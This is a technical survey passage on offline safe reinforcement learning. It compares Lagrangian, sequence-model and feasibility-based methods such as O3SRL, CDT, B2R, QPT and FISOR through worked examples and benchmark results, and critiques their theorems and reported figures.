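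The pessimistic cost critic guides the policy but does not set λ. λ depends on whether the policy's cost is over or under the limit, so setting it requires an accurate estimate of that cost. Hong and colleagues therefore require the log to cover every candidate policy. Their coverage coefficient is the root mean square, over the log, of the ratio between the policy's visit frequencies and the log's. If a policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the log, and otherwise visits the same states, the ratio is 100 on 1% of the records and the coefficient is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. Like CBPL's β, the coefficient is infinite if the log lacks an action that some candidate policy takes.

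The guarantee also assumes that the function class contains the true values of every candidate policy and that the weight class contains the visit ratio of an optimal one. A further assumption is that some policy keeps every cost at least φ/(1 − γ) below its limit, for a known φ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mixture exceeds each cost limit by at most a constant times ε and falls short of the best reward by at most a constant times ε. The required number of records grows in proportion to

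(coverage coefficient)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²)

and with the logarithm of the sizes of the function classes. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ alone is 100 million. To meet the limit exactly, the user can give the algorithm a slightly stricter one, which absorbs the error.

The assumption about φ also determines how large λ must be allowed to grow. The optimal λ times the safest policy's spare budget cannot exceed the reward that policy gives up. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, that reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal λ is at most 1/φ. Hong and colleagues therefore set B to 1 + 1/φ.

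PDCA exceeded the budget on four of five BulletSafetyGym tasks, with costs between 2.3 and 3.5 times the limit, averaged over budgets of 10, 20 and 40. These costs were slightly lower than COptiDICE's on the same tasks. Hong and colleagues describe their costs as discounted, whereas DSRL uses undiscounted totals. If that description is accurate, PDCA's violations were larger than these figures show.

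### O3SRL: a game with five prices

Chemingui and colleagues treat the problem as a game between an offline learner and an online optimiser that picks λ. The learner needs no cost critic. It runs a standard offline method on the log with a modified reward:

r′ = r − λ × (c − (1 − γ) × l)

With a budget of 5 and γ = 0.99, each step has a cost allowance of 0.05, and the discounted allowances add up to 5.

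The optimiser picks from a small set of multipliers, usually five values between 0 and 5. It uses EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices that reveal only the outcome of the chosen option. A multiplier becomes less likely to be chosen again after a round in which the learner achieved a high value of r′, because the optimiser is designed to minimise that value. The policy gets ten training updates between changes of multiplier.

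This removes the separate off-policy evaluation that CBPL and PDCA perform in every round, which saves computation. But EXP3 still needs an estimate of the current policy's value from the log, and the theory assumes that the learner's own estimate is correct on average. Extrapolation error can violate that assumption.

In their proof of convergence, Chemingui and colleagues also argue that any positive cap on λ is sufficient, because a solution with a positive λ remains a solution when λ is replaced by 1. Both the reason and the conclusion are wrong in the example with A and B, where the correct λ is 1/3. The policy's best score is 13 at λ = 1, from A alone, and about 7.7 at λ = 1/3, so λ = 1 does not minimise the score. With a cap of 0.2, the policy would stay on B forever. The cap also mattered in their own experiments, where lowering it from 5 to 2 raised the cost from 0.11 to 8.07 times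 the budget on CarCircle and from 0.23 to 13.32 times on DroneCircle.

The other problem is that EXP3's guarantee holds only if the policy is fixed before the optimiser draws a multiplier, but in the analysed algorithm the learner responds to the multiplier after it is drawn. In the example, a learner that responds fully to multipliers of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5 would achieve values of 9, 15, 25, 35 and 45. EXP3 would settle on the lowest value, at a multiplier of zero, and the policy would take B at a cost of 14. The practical version may avoid this because ten small updates barely change the policy. With 100 updates per multiplier, costs rose to 3.7 times the budget on DroneRun and 4.9 times on DroneCircle, although Chemingui and colleagues attribute the rise to late changes in the multiplier.

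The practical version also returns the last policy instead of the average that the theorem covers. Even so, with a budget of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within the limit on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. With a budget of 10, it met the limit on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

The average obscures a failure on DroneRun, where one of the three trained policies incurred about twice its cost budget. The normalised cost there was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Because costs cannot be negative, a deviation that large is possible only if two seeds had a cost of about zero and the third about 2.

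A well-chosen fixed multiplier can do almost as well as O3SRL at a small budget. On DroneCircle with a budget of 5, the fourth of the five multipliers gave a reward of 0.47 at zero cost, against 0.49 for O3SRL. With a budget of 40, O3SRL's advantage was larger, at 0.65 against 0.52. But someone with only logged data cannot tell in advance which fixed multiplier or which cap to use.

### DRCORL: switching between reward and cost

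Guo and colleagues, whose bound on the distance from the behaviour policy appeared earlier, propose DRCORL, which first trains a diffusion model on the log. Training adds random noise to logged actions, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The prediction also shows how to change an action to make it more typical of the log.

The final policy is a simple normal distribution over actions, which runs much faster than a diffusion model. DRCORL penalises the policy's KL divergence from the diffusion model in the direction that favours one common behaviour. On the junction log, the policy would tend either to wait or to pull out. The opposite direction would favour a policy spread over both actions, which might edge out, an action that isn't in the log.

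To judge safety, DRCORL trains several cost critics and uses their mean plus k times their standard deviation. Five estimates of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, so with k = 2 the upper estimate is 10.8. The learner compares this number with the budget l and two margins:

- below l − h⁻, it follows the gradient that raises reward
- above l + h⁺, it follows the gradient that lowers cost
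- in between, it combines the two

If the gradients conflict in the middle zone, the learner removes the part of each that opposes the other and averages what remains. For a reward gradient of (1, 0) and a cost gradient of (−1, 1), the result is (0.25, 0.75), which makes progress on both objectives.

The ensemble only measures how much its critics disagree. Critics trained on the same records can make the same mistake, and if all five wrongly estimate a cost of 6, the upper estimate is also 6. DRCORL adds a penalty that raises the cost estimates for the policy's actions, much as CPQ does for unfamiliar actions. DRCORL's convergence theorem still allows a constraint violation that depends on the error of offline evaluation, and the proof leaves out the diffusion penalty.

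Guo and colleagues report four speed-limit tasks with a budget of 10. DRCORL met the budget on all of them:

| Robot | DRCORL reward / cost | BCQ-Lag reward / cost | COptiDICE reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 8.40 | 0.99 / 11.41 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.61 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.14 / 7.84 |
| Walker | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 2.34 |

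Some of the baseline figures look unreliable. BEAR-Lag has normalised costs of 104 and 124 on two of these tasks, but the tasks have a maximum cost of 1 per step and last at most 1,000 steps, so the normalised cost cannot exceed 100 at a budget of 10. Guo and colleagues ran CDT with default settings and got a cost of 6.04 on the ant task, whereas Kim and colleagues quote 0.91 for CDT on that task from another paper, apparently at the same budget.

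### Safe Diffusion Q-learning

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, use the diffusion model itself as the policy and minimise

imitation loss − η × Qr + λ × max(0, Qc − κ)

Qr is the lower of two reward critics, Qc the higher of two cost critics, and κ the cost threshold. Here the weight λ stays fixed even when the policy exceeds the budget. Like CPQ, the method applies the threshold to each action separately. With η = 1 and the imitation loss ignored, the objective in the running example favours B if λ is below 1 and A if λ is above 1, but never the better mixture of the two.

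Their theorem bounds the excess cost by the sum of a critic error, a term that shrinks as λ grows, and a term for the difference between starting states and logged states. The derivation is sound, but it assumes away most of the difficulty by requiring the cost critics to be accurate for every state and action, including those missing from the log.

The allowances are also large. If γ = 0.99 and rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the second term includes 200η/λ. In a log of 1,000-step episodes whose starting states never recur, the third term is almost 200, although no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100.

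Safe Diffusion Q-learning had an average cost below half the budget on each of the 12 DSRL tasks tested. On ten of the tasks, it earned more reward than cloning the safe episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues give only normalised costs and do not state the budget in cost units.

### Small budgets side by side

Kim and colleagues also built a diffusion version of their method, D-CORSDICE, and tested it with a single tight budget. Its average cost was within the limit on all 26 tasks. Six BulletSafetyGym tasks appear in the results for D-CORSDICE, O3SRL and Safe Diffusion Q-learning (Safe-DQL). The first three columns of figures give normalised reward and cost, and the last two give the cost of COptiDICE as measured in two of the papers:

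| Task | O3SRL | D-CORSDICE | Safe-DQL | COptiDICE, Chemingui and colleagues | COptiDICE, Kushwaha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.25 / 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.00 | 10.83 | 11.32 |
| CarRun | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.30 | 3.26 | 0.68 |
| BallCircle | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.40 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.06 | 9.41 | 32.60 |
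| CarCircle | 0.66 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 10.82 | 7.73 |
| AntCircle | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 17.40 | 3.91 |

All three newer methods stay within the limit on every task, a clear improvement on COptiDICE. But the table can't be used to rank them against one another, because COptiDICE's own results vary more between two papers than most of the new methods' results differ from each other. Its cost on AntCircle is more than four times as high in one paper as in the other, and on AntRun it counts as safe in only one of them.

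## Can imitation and sequence models keep to a budget without a cost critic?

Lagrangian methods need an estimate of the new policy's cost, and most of their failures begin with that estimate. Imitation doesn't need one because the log records each episode's total cost, which a learner can use to choose which episodes to copy.

### Copying only the episodes within the budget

BC-Safe deletes every episode over the budget and clones the rest. It is hard to beat on safety because it never relies on the estimated cost of an unfamiliar action, and because the episodes it copies usually have an average cost well below the budget. If their costs are spread evenly between 0 and a budget of 20, a perfect copy averages 10, which leaves a margin of 10 for copying errors.

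*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team that built DSRL, compared seven methods on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost budget of 10. Only BC-Safe and the paper's own method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), stayed within the budget on all five. CDT's average reward was 83 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 71 for BC-Safe, but its average cost was also higher, at 72% of the budget compared with 39%. About half of the difference in reward came from one task, flying a drone down a corridor, where CDT scored 64 and BC-Safe 33.

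*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* contains the largest test at a single small budget. It reports a cost below 1 for BC-Safe on 37 of the 38 DSRL tasks at a budget of 10. The exception, CarCircle2, is probably an error, because the reported reward of 0.54 and cost of 3.38 are identical to BC-Safe's published averages over budgets of 20, 40 and 80.

BC-Safe earns less reward than it could because it copies whole episodes. On the junction log, it learns the cautious trip, which earns 5, and misses the stitched trip, which would earn 9. BC-Safe also needs a new model for every budget, and a smaller budget leaves it fewer episodes to copy.

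### A model that reads the remaining budget

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) keeps all the episodes and labels them. A transformer is a neural network for sequences, the same kind that language models use. For each of the most recent steps, CDT's input contains the reward still to come in that episode, the cost still to come, the state and the action. The network learns to predict the next action. On the junction log, the training examples are:

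| Trip | State | Reward to come | Cost to come | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | approach | 5 | 0 | slow |
| cautious | junction | 3 | 0 | wait |
| hasty | approach | 11 | 50 | brisk |
| hasty | junction | 5 | 50 | pull out |

When the policy runs, nobody knows the future totals, so the user supplies targets. After each step, the program subtracts from these targets the reward and cost that the agent received. With a reward target of 5 and a cost target of 0, the model reproduces the cautious trip.

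Targets of 9 and 0 describe the stitched trip, but no logged approach has those labels, so the network could output either approach or something in between. Liu and colleagues handle such conflicts with data augmentation. They draw a cost target at random, then a reward target higher than any logged episode achieved at that cost. They copy the highest-reward episode within the cost target and add a constant to its reward labels and another to its cost labels, so that the labels at the start match the drawn targets. Training on the copy teaches the model to fall back on the best safe episode when a user sets a reward target too high for the cost target.

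At the junction, this procedure relabels the cautious trip with a starting reward of 9, so the model learns to respond to a request for a reward of 9 and a cost of 0 with the slow approach. The augmentation makes the model safer, but it also trains it against stitching, because it treats any target that no logged episode reached as impossible, even when combining two episodes would reach it.

The model's output is a normal distribution over actions, and training minimises

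−log π(a | inputs) − λ × H

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random the distribution is. Without the augmentation, the average cost on the five tasks rose from 0.72 to 1.54, and the policy exceeded the budget on every one. With a single predicted action instead of a distribution, the average cost was 4.55, mostly because of one task with a cost of 17.5. The entropy term made little difference.

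CDT's main advantage is that one trained model serves several budgets. Liu and colleagues held the reward target fixed and varied the cost target. The measured cost rose with the target but stayed below it, and levelled off when the target exceeded the highest cost in the log. A simpler model, trained by behavior cloning with only the episode's total cost as an extra input, failed beyond that point, as its cost jumped on one task and its reward fell on others.

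These five tasks were relatively easy, though. CDT exceeded the budget on 17 of the 38 DSRL tasks in 2023. In the Q-learning Penalized Transformer tests, it exceeded a budget of 10 on 14 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks.

### Why rare targets are unreliable

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what such a model learns when it has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. Let F be the pair of targets and πβ the behaviour policy. The model then chooses actions with probability

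π(a | s, F) = πβ(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

where P(F | s) is the chance that a logged episode passing through s ends with exactly those totals. Actions that often preceded the desired outcome become more likely.

An action can precede a good outcome by luck. Suppose the junction log holds 1,000 trips, half of them hasty, and 2% of the hasty drivers pull out without colliding. The log then contains ten trips with a reward of 11 and no cost. If a user asks for a reward of 11 and a cost of 0, P(F | s) at the approach is 0.01 and P(F | s, brisk) is 0.02, so the model approaches briskly with probability 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1. It then always pulls out at the junction and collides on 98% of trips, for an expected cost of 49.

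BC-Safe does much better with the same log. It also trains on the ten lucky trips, but together with 500 cautious ones, so the cloned policy pulls out on about 2% of trips and has an expected cost of about 1. Conditioning on a high reward removes the influence of the cautious trips.

Bai and colleagues' theorem puts a limit on the gap between the target and the average result:

C × ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

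H is the number of steps, ε is the chance at each step that the reward, cost or next state differs from its usual value, α is the smallest share of episodes from any starting state that match the targets, and C is a constant. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, ε is one in a million, H = 1,000 and C = 1, the limit is 102 units when α is 1% and about 1,000 when α is 0.1%. The second limit is useless because no total can exceed 1,000, and even the first is too loose for a budget of 20.

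If ε is zero, the bound is zero no matter how rare the target is. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it covers only the effect of luck. With a finite log, rarity is a separate problem, since a target reached in 1% of 1,000 episodes leaves only ten examples to learn from. The printed inequality for cost also limits only how far the cost can fall below its target, when a budget needs a limit on how far it can rise above. But the proof uses absolute differences, and a version that keeps all its probability weights limits overshooting in the same way.

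Experiments with reduced datasets partly support the argument. When Bai and colleagues kept only the 60% of half-cheetah episodes with the lowest rewards, CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64. On the walker, CDT's cost stayed at about zero after the same change.

### The budget as a boundary

In CDT, a cost target of 20 selects the behaviour of episodes that cost about 20. A user with a budget of 20 would be equally happy with an episode that cost 3. Su and colleagues built Boundary-to-Region (B2R) around this difference. B2R deletes the episodes over the budget, as BC-Safe does, and shifts the cost labels of the rest:

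new label = old label + (budget − total cost of the episode)

With a budget of 20, the label for an episode with a total cost of 3 now starts at 20 and ends at 17. All safe episodes therefore start with the same label, so the model can draw on all of them when the user enters the budget. The model is still trained to predict the logged action.

After the shift, the label is the budget minus the cost incurred so far, because the old label minus the episode's total cost is the negative of the cost so far. The new label therefore contains no information about the future. B2R is in effect BC-Safe with a reward target and a running account of the budget. The reward target can still select lucky episodes, as at the junction.

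In earlier results, B2R's average cost was within the budget on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. To test whether this was simply because B2R aims for a lower cost, Su and colleagues also gave CDT stricter cost targets, at 70%, 80% and 90% of the budget. On one driving task, with roads of medium difficulty and average traffic, CDT's cost was between 1.85 and 1.97 with the full budget and with each stricter target, while B2R's was 0.63. On the other three tasks they tested, CDT was already safe without a stricter target.

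Reducing the number of safe episodes gave mixed results. In BallCircle, B2R's cost was 0.88 with 20% of the safe episodes and 2.50 with 5%. On the medium driving log, it was 2.57 with 20% but 0.33 with 5%, which doesn't fit Su and colleagues' description of a graceful decline.

Filtering ties B2R to one budget, but a single model can cover several if it is trained on merged copies of the log, each filtered and shifted for a different budget. On three tasks, a model trained this way for budgets of 10, 20 and 40 performed about as well as three separate models. On an easy driving log with sparse traffic, the separate models had costs of 0.26, 1.08 and 0.81 times their budgets, so the one for a budget of 20 exceeded it. The main table doesn't show this violation because it reports averages.

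Su and colleagues' safety theorem sets a lower limit on cost than its assumptions justify. They assume that the total cost the model implicitly predicts is at least δ/2 below the budget, and that its average error is at most σ per step. Over H steps, these assumptions limit the average cost to the budget − δ/2 + σH, but the theorem states a limit of the budget − δ + σH. With a budget of 20, δ = 10 and σH = 8, the theorem's limit is 18, but the average cost could be 23 under its assumptions. A user could not check the assumptions directly, because the model outputs actions but not costs.

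### Learning what to avoid

BC-Safe and B2R discard the unsafe episodes, a practice that Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) argue against in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*. Their method, TraC, puts the safe episodes with the highest rewards in a desirable set. The undesirable set contains every unsafe episode and the safe ones with the lowest rewards. Desirable episodes with higher rewards get more weight, while all unsafe episodes are weighted equally.

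TraC scores an episode by how much more likely the new policy makes its actions than a reference policy cloned from the whole log:

score = Σ γᵗ × α × log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)]

A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the episode is desirable, and training adjusts the policy so that these probabilities match the labels. At the junction, the reference policy picks each action half the time. If the new policy chooses to approach slowly and to wait with probability 0.9 each time, and γ and α are both 1, the cautious trip scores 2 × ln 1.8 = 1.18 and the hasty one 2 × ln 0.2 = −3.22. The sigmoid turns these scores into probabilities of 0.76 and 0.04. It also keeps training stable. Without it, training could push down the log-probability of bad actions forever, because a logarithm has no lower limit.

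Training on the unsafe episodes helps keep TraC from imitating risky actions that happened to end safely. In the log with ten lucky trips, the same actions occur in 490 trips that ended in a collision, and these outweigh the lucky trips unless the desirable set has a very large weight. But each episode has only one label, which doesn't identify the action that caused the collision. TraC therefore makes both the brisk approach and pulling out less likely, and it learns the cautious trip, as BC-Safe does.

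Bai and colleagues ran or collected results for TraC on 34 DSRL tasks, leaving out the four button-pressing ones. Their averages over three budgets put it ahead of BC-Safe on reward in every suite:

| Method | SafetyGymnasium reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym reward / cost | MetaDrive reward / cost | Tasks with cost below 1 (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 28 |
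| CDT | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 23 |
| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 30 |
| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 29 |

TraC's driving figures are uncertain. Su and colleagues report an average reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for it on the same nine logs.

### Generating the missing episodes

If a log has too few episodes with high reward and low cost, another option is to generate more. OASIS, a 2024 method, trains a diffusion model on the log and uses it to generate data with a chosen combination of low cost and high reward. A standard offline learner then trains on the resulting data. In the tests described here, that learner was BCQ-Lag, so OASIS still used a cost critic, but trained it on more suitable data.

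On six BulletSafetyGym tasks, Su and colleagues report an average reward of 0.55 and cost of 0.53 for OASIS, which was safe on all six. B2R had a reward of 0.63 and a cost of 0.33. OASIS did much worse in the wider test at a budget of 10. In SafetyGymnasium its average cost was 4.37 and its worst was 30.7, while in MetaDrive it had hardly any cost but a reward of −0.02. On DroneRun and CarCircle, where it was safe in the first comparison, its costs were 3.29 and 2.42 in the second. The smaller budget may explain part of this. Generated data also has a basic weakness, because nobody measured what the generated actions would have cost.

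### Putting the critics back

A cost critic averages over every trip on which a driver pulled out, so in the log with ten lucky trips it gives pulling out a cost of 49. It also estimates the cost of the brisk approach from what the policy does next, so the approach has a cost of 0 for a driver who waits. Labels on whole episodes can't do either, so two methods from 2026 add critics to a sequence model.

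The last row of the table above, RCDT, is Bai and colleagues' own method. It trains on CDT's imitation loss, weighted toward episodes with high reward and low cost. It adds a bonus for the estimated reward of the model's actions and a penalty λ for their estimated cost. λ rises while that estimated cost exceeds a reference value of 10. RCDT had the highest average reward in every suite, but it exceeded the budget on five of the 34 tasks. TraC, which has no critic, exceeded it on four.

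The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) uses critics in training and again when it acts. Its training loss is

imitation error − α₁ × Qr + α₂ × Qc

where Qr and Qc are the reward and cost critics' estimates for the model's own actions. When the policy runs, the program gives the transformer about 50 different reward targets with the same cost target, and collects the action it proposes for each. It discards actions whose Qc is above the remaining budget and takes the one with the highest Qr. At the junction, a high reward target could produce the brisk approach and a low one could then produce waiting, so QPT can assemble the stitched trip.

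On the hopping robot, CDT-style augmentation without critics gave a reward of 0.54 and a cost of 0.65. Adding only the reward critic during training raised these to 0.85 and 0.99, while adding only the cost critic lowered them to 0.15 and 0.22. Training with both critics gave 0.69 and 0.51. Choosing among many proposals then raised the reward to 0.88 and reduced the cost slightly, to 0.45. On a difficult driving log with dense traffic, choosing among proposals hardly changed the result.

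QPT's cost was below 1 on all 38 tasks at a budget of 10, and its reward was higher than BC-Safe's on 33. Most of the gain came in MetaDrive, where QPT's average reward was 0.71 and BC-Safe's was 0.36. The gains in SafetyGymnasium (0.42 against 0.36) and BulletSafetyGym (0.62 against 0.58) were small, and on three of the button-pressing tasks QPT did worse than the least successful logged episode.

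QPT's perfect safety record may partly reflect luck. For every method, the researchers reported the configuration with the highest reward among those whose measured cost was below 1. When measurements are noisy, this favours configurations that were lucky in the test, and 13 of QPT's 38 costs are between 0.90 and 0.99. The accompanying theorem doesn't remove this doubt, because it derives the improvement from the assumption that the critics make good actions more likely.

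The critics also reintroduce familiar errors. QPT trains its cost critic using the lower of two estimates, which adds to the underestimation described earlier. It also compares a discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted budget, so on a long drive, a car with 20 units of budget left can pass the check even though it will incur 100 units of cost.

B2R and QPT have published results for four of the same tasks at the same budget of 10:

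| Task | BC-Safe reward / cost | B2R reward / cost | QPT reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.55 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.95 |
| AntVelocity | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 0.99 / 0.78 |
| Driving, easy roads, sparse traffic | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.98 |
| Driving, medium roads, average traffic | 0.36 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.66 |

The figures come from different papers and cover only four tasks. Still, on all four, B2R achieves more than half of QPT's gain in reward over BC-Safe without estimating any costs, and its cost is lower than QPT's. A sequence model can evidently keep to a budget without a cost critic when the log contains enough good safe episodes. The case for adding a cost critic back is strongest where safe, high-reward behaviour is scattered in pieces across episodes or where chance decides many outcomes. DSRL is a poor test of the second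 condition because many of its tasks have little randomness once an episode has started.

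## Can a log show from which states a violation is still avoidable?

Every method so far allows some cost as long as the average stays within a budget. If even a single collision is unacceptable, any visit to a forbidden state counts as a violation. To avoid one, the policy often has to act well before any cost appears.

### Safe now, but too late to brake

Suppose a car that cannot swerve drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. From 50 metres away, it can stop with 10 metres to spare. From 30 metres away, it hits the lorry after two seconds even with the brakes fully on, although its cost so far is zero. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every future violation from it, so the state at 50 metres is feasible and the state at 30 metres is not.

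Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, built a method called FISOR on this distinction. It uses a function h(s) that is positive in forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. The reachability value of a state, an idea from control theory, is the worst future h under the best policy:

V*(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(sₜ)

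A state is feasible exactly when V*(s) ≤ 0. The learner computes the value with a backup that takes a maximum where the cost backup takes a sum:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′))

Here V_h(s′) is the lowest Q_h of any action in the next state. Suppose the car must keep 5 metres from the lorry, so that h is 5 minus the gap in metres, and the cost is h where h is positive. With γ = 0.99, a car that starts braking at 42 metres has these values:

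| Time (s) | Gap (m) | h | Cost | Reachability value | Discounted sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | −37 | 0 | 2.3 | 288.7 |
| 1 | 24.5 | −19.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 291.6 |
| 2 | 12 | −7 | 0 | 2.9 | 294.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 297.5 |
| 4 onwards | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 300 |

The reachability value stays close to 3, the largest intrusion into the forbidden zone. The sum reaches 300 because the stopped car keeps incurring cost.

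If the sum of costs and the reachability value were both exact, they would identify the same feasible states. When they are estimated, the reachability value tolerates more error. For a car that brakes at 50 metres, the sum of costs is exactly 0, so any overestimate makes the state look infeasible. Its reachability value is −5.7, so a small error does not change the classification. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the reachability value with a cost value on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, the average reward fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the average normalised cost rose from 0.10 to 1.12.

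### A hard constraint with a tolerance

The DSRL logs contain costs but no margins such as the distance to a lorry. FISOR therefore sets h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive. With only two levels, the backup has a simple solution:

V_h = −1 + 26 × E[γᵀ]

If T is the number of steps until the first violation, the average E[γᵀ] is the discounted probability of a future violation, so V_h is a rescaled risk critic. V_h is at most zero when this discounted probability is at most 1/26, or about 3.8%. In a task with randomness, FISOR's hard constraint therefore allows a small risk. Replacing 25 with 99 would lower the limit to 1%. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 for convenience, not safety, because training worked best when the average predicted value was near zero.

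Discounting also hides distant violations. With γ = 0.99, a state from which a violation is certain still counts as feasible if the violation is more than 324 steps away. This hardly matters for braking but could matter for a drone that flies too far from its charger.

### Learning the boundary from logged actions

The backup uses the lowest Q_h in the next state. Searching over all actions would tend to pick unfamiliar ones whose danger the critic underestimates, so FISOR trains V_h on logged actions only. It weights the squared error by 0.9 when an action's Q_h is below V_h and by 0.1 when it is above, which pulls V_h towards the Q_h of the safest logged action.

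If the estimates were exact and the task had no randomness, a state this method marks as feasible would be feasible, because the log contains an escape from it. The "infeasible" label is less reliable, because the state may have an escape that no recorded driver tried, such as swerving.

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 also make the learned region smaller than the log justifies. If the collision at the junction is a state with h = 25 and γ = 0.99, waiting has a Q_h of −1 and pulling out has 24.7. If half the logged drivers waited, V_h settles at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 24.7 ≈ 1.6. FISOR would then mark the junction as infeasible, although any driver can wait there. The label would change only if at least 73% of the logged drivers waited. The method therefore depends on how common a safe action is in the log, a dependence that CPQ was designed to avoid. A weight above 0.9 would lower the required share,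 and Zheng and colleagues confirm in a small navigation task that lower weights shrink the feasible region.

### Reward in feasible states, damage control elsewhere

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model that imitates the logged actions with different weights:

- in a feasible state, exp(3 × Aᵣ) if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise
- in an infeasible state, exp(−5 × A_h)

The advantages Aᵣ and A_h measure how much an action's reward or danger exceeds the state's value. When the policy runs, it generates 16 actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h. Each critic's training does not depend on the policy, so it avoids the swings of a Lagrange multiplier.

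On the evenly mixed junction log, the weights lead the policy to wait, so it never collides. But both approaches look equally dangerous because they lead to a junction marked as infeasible, so the policy has no reason to prefer the brisk one. It takes each approach half the time and earns an expected reward of 7, compared with 9 for the stitched trip. If 80% of the drivers had waited, the junction would be marked as feasible and the policy would find the stitched trip.

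Zheng and colleagues' safety argument is sound if the values are exact and the task has no randomness, because an action with Q_h ≤ 0 then leads to another feasible state, where the same rule applies. They also claim in a lemma that choosing the highest Aᵣ in every feasible state maximises total reward, but this is true only without the safety constraint, because the reward critic's values allow for unsafe later actions.

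Suppose one road leads to a choice between an unsafe action with a reward of 10 and a safe action with a reward of 1, while another road leads to a safe reward of 5. FISOR's reward critic includes the unsafe action, so it values the roads at 10 and 5, and FISOR takes the first. It then has to act safely and earns 1. CPQ avoids this mistake by leaving actions that it estimates would exceed the constraint limit out of its reward backup. The error reduces FISOR's reward but not its safety.

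### Low cost, but rarely zero

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks, using the same settings for all of them. The cost budget was 10 in SafetyGymnasium and 5 in the other two suites. FISOR's average cost was within the budget on all 26 tasks, which none of the six other methods achieved.

However, the method is meant to prevent all violations, and its measured cost was zero on only seven tasks. On CarPush2, it averaged 8.9 cost units per episode. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method keeps average cost low than that it enforces hard constraints.

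Without the part of the objective that teaches the policy what to do in infeasible states, the average normalised cost on six car tasks rose from 0.53 to 4.09. A policy that has learned only how to stay safe doesn't know how to act after an error takes it into an infeasible state.

FISOR's caution also lowers its reward. In the comparison by Koirala and colleagues, FISOR's average reward was 0.30 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.39 in BulletSafetyGym, compared with 0.38 and 0.52 for cloning the safe episodes. FISOR had the higher reward only in MetaDrive, with 0.36 compared with 0.18.

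### Attempts to recover the reward

LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the logged actions instead of classifying states. It gives more weight to actions with a low estimated sum of future costs, so codes near the middle of the latent space produce typical low-cost actions. LSPC-O restricts the codes to a narrow range around the middle and learns which of them give the most reward. The width of the range controls the level of caution, but the method does not relate this width to a budget or to a probability of violation. Koirala and colleagues name this as a key limitation.

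Their bound on the excess cost is too loose to fill the gap. With γ = 0.99, a cost of at most 1 per step and divergences of only 0.01 between the policies involved, it allows an excess of about 2,800, although no discounted cost can exceed 100. According to a further theorem, more data shrinks the reward gap, but the proof wrongly drops the ratio between the optimal policy's state frequencies and the log's on the grounds that the ratio averages 1. If the optimal policy spends all its time in a state that makes up 1% of the log, and the learned policy is wrong only there, the proof understates the error by a factor of 100.

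To label states, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* scores each logged action by the highest discounted cost within the next H steps of the episode, then uses the scores to train a classifier for safe and unsafe actions. This is simple, but the score depends on what the recorded driver did next, even if a better driver could have avoided the cost. With γ = 0.9, the brisk approach to the junction scores 0.9 × 50 = 45 because the hasty driver then pulled out, so the stitched trip looks dangerous. The abstract reports competitive performance on DSRL, with the clearest advantage in safety.

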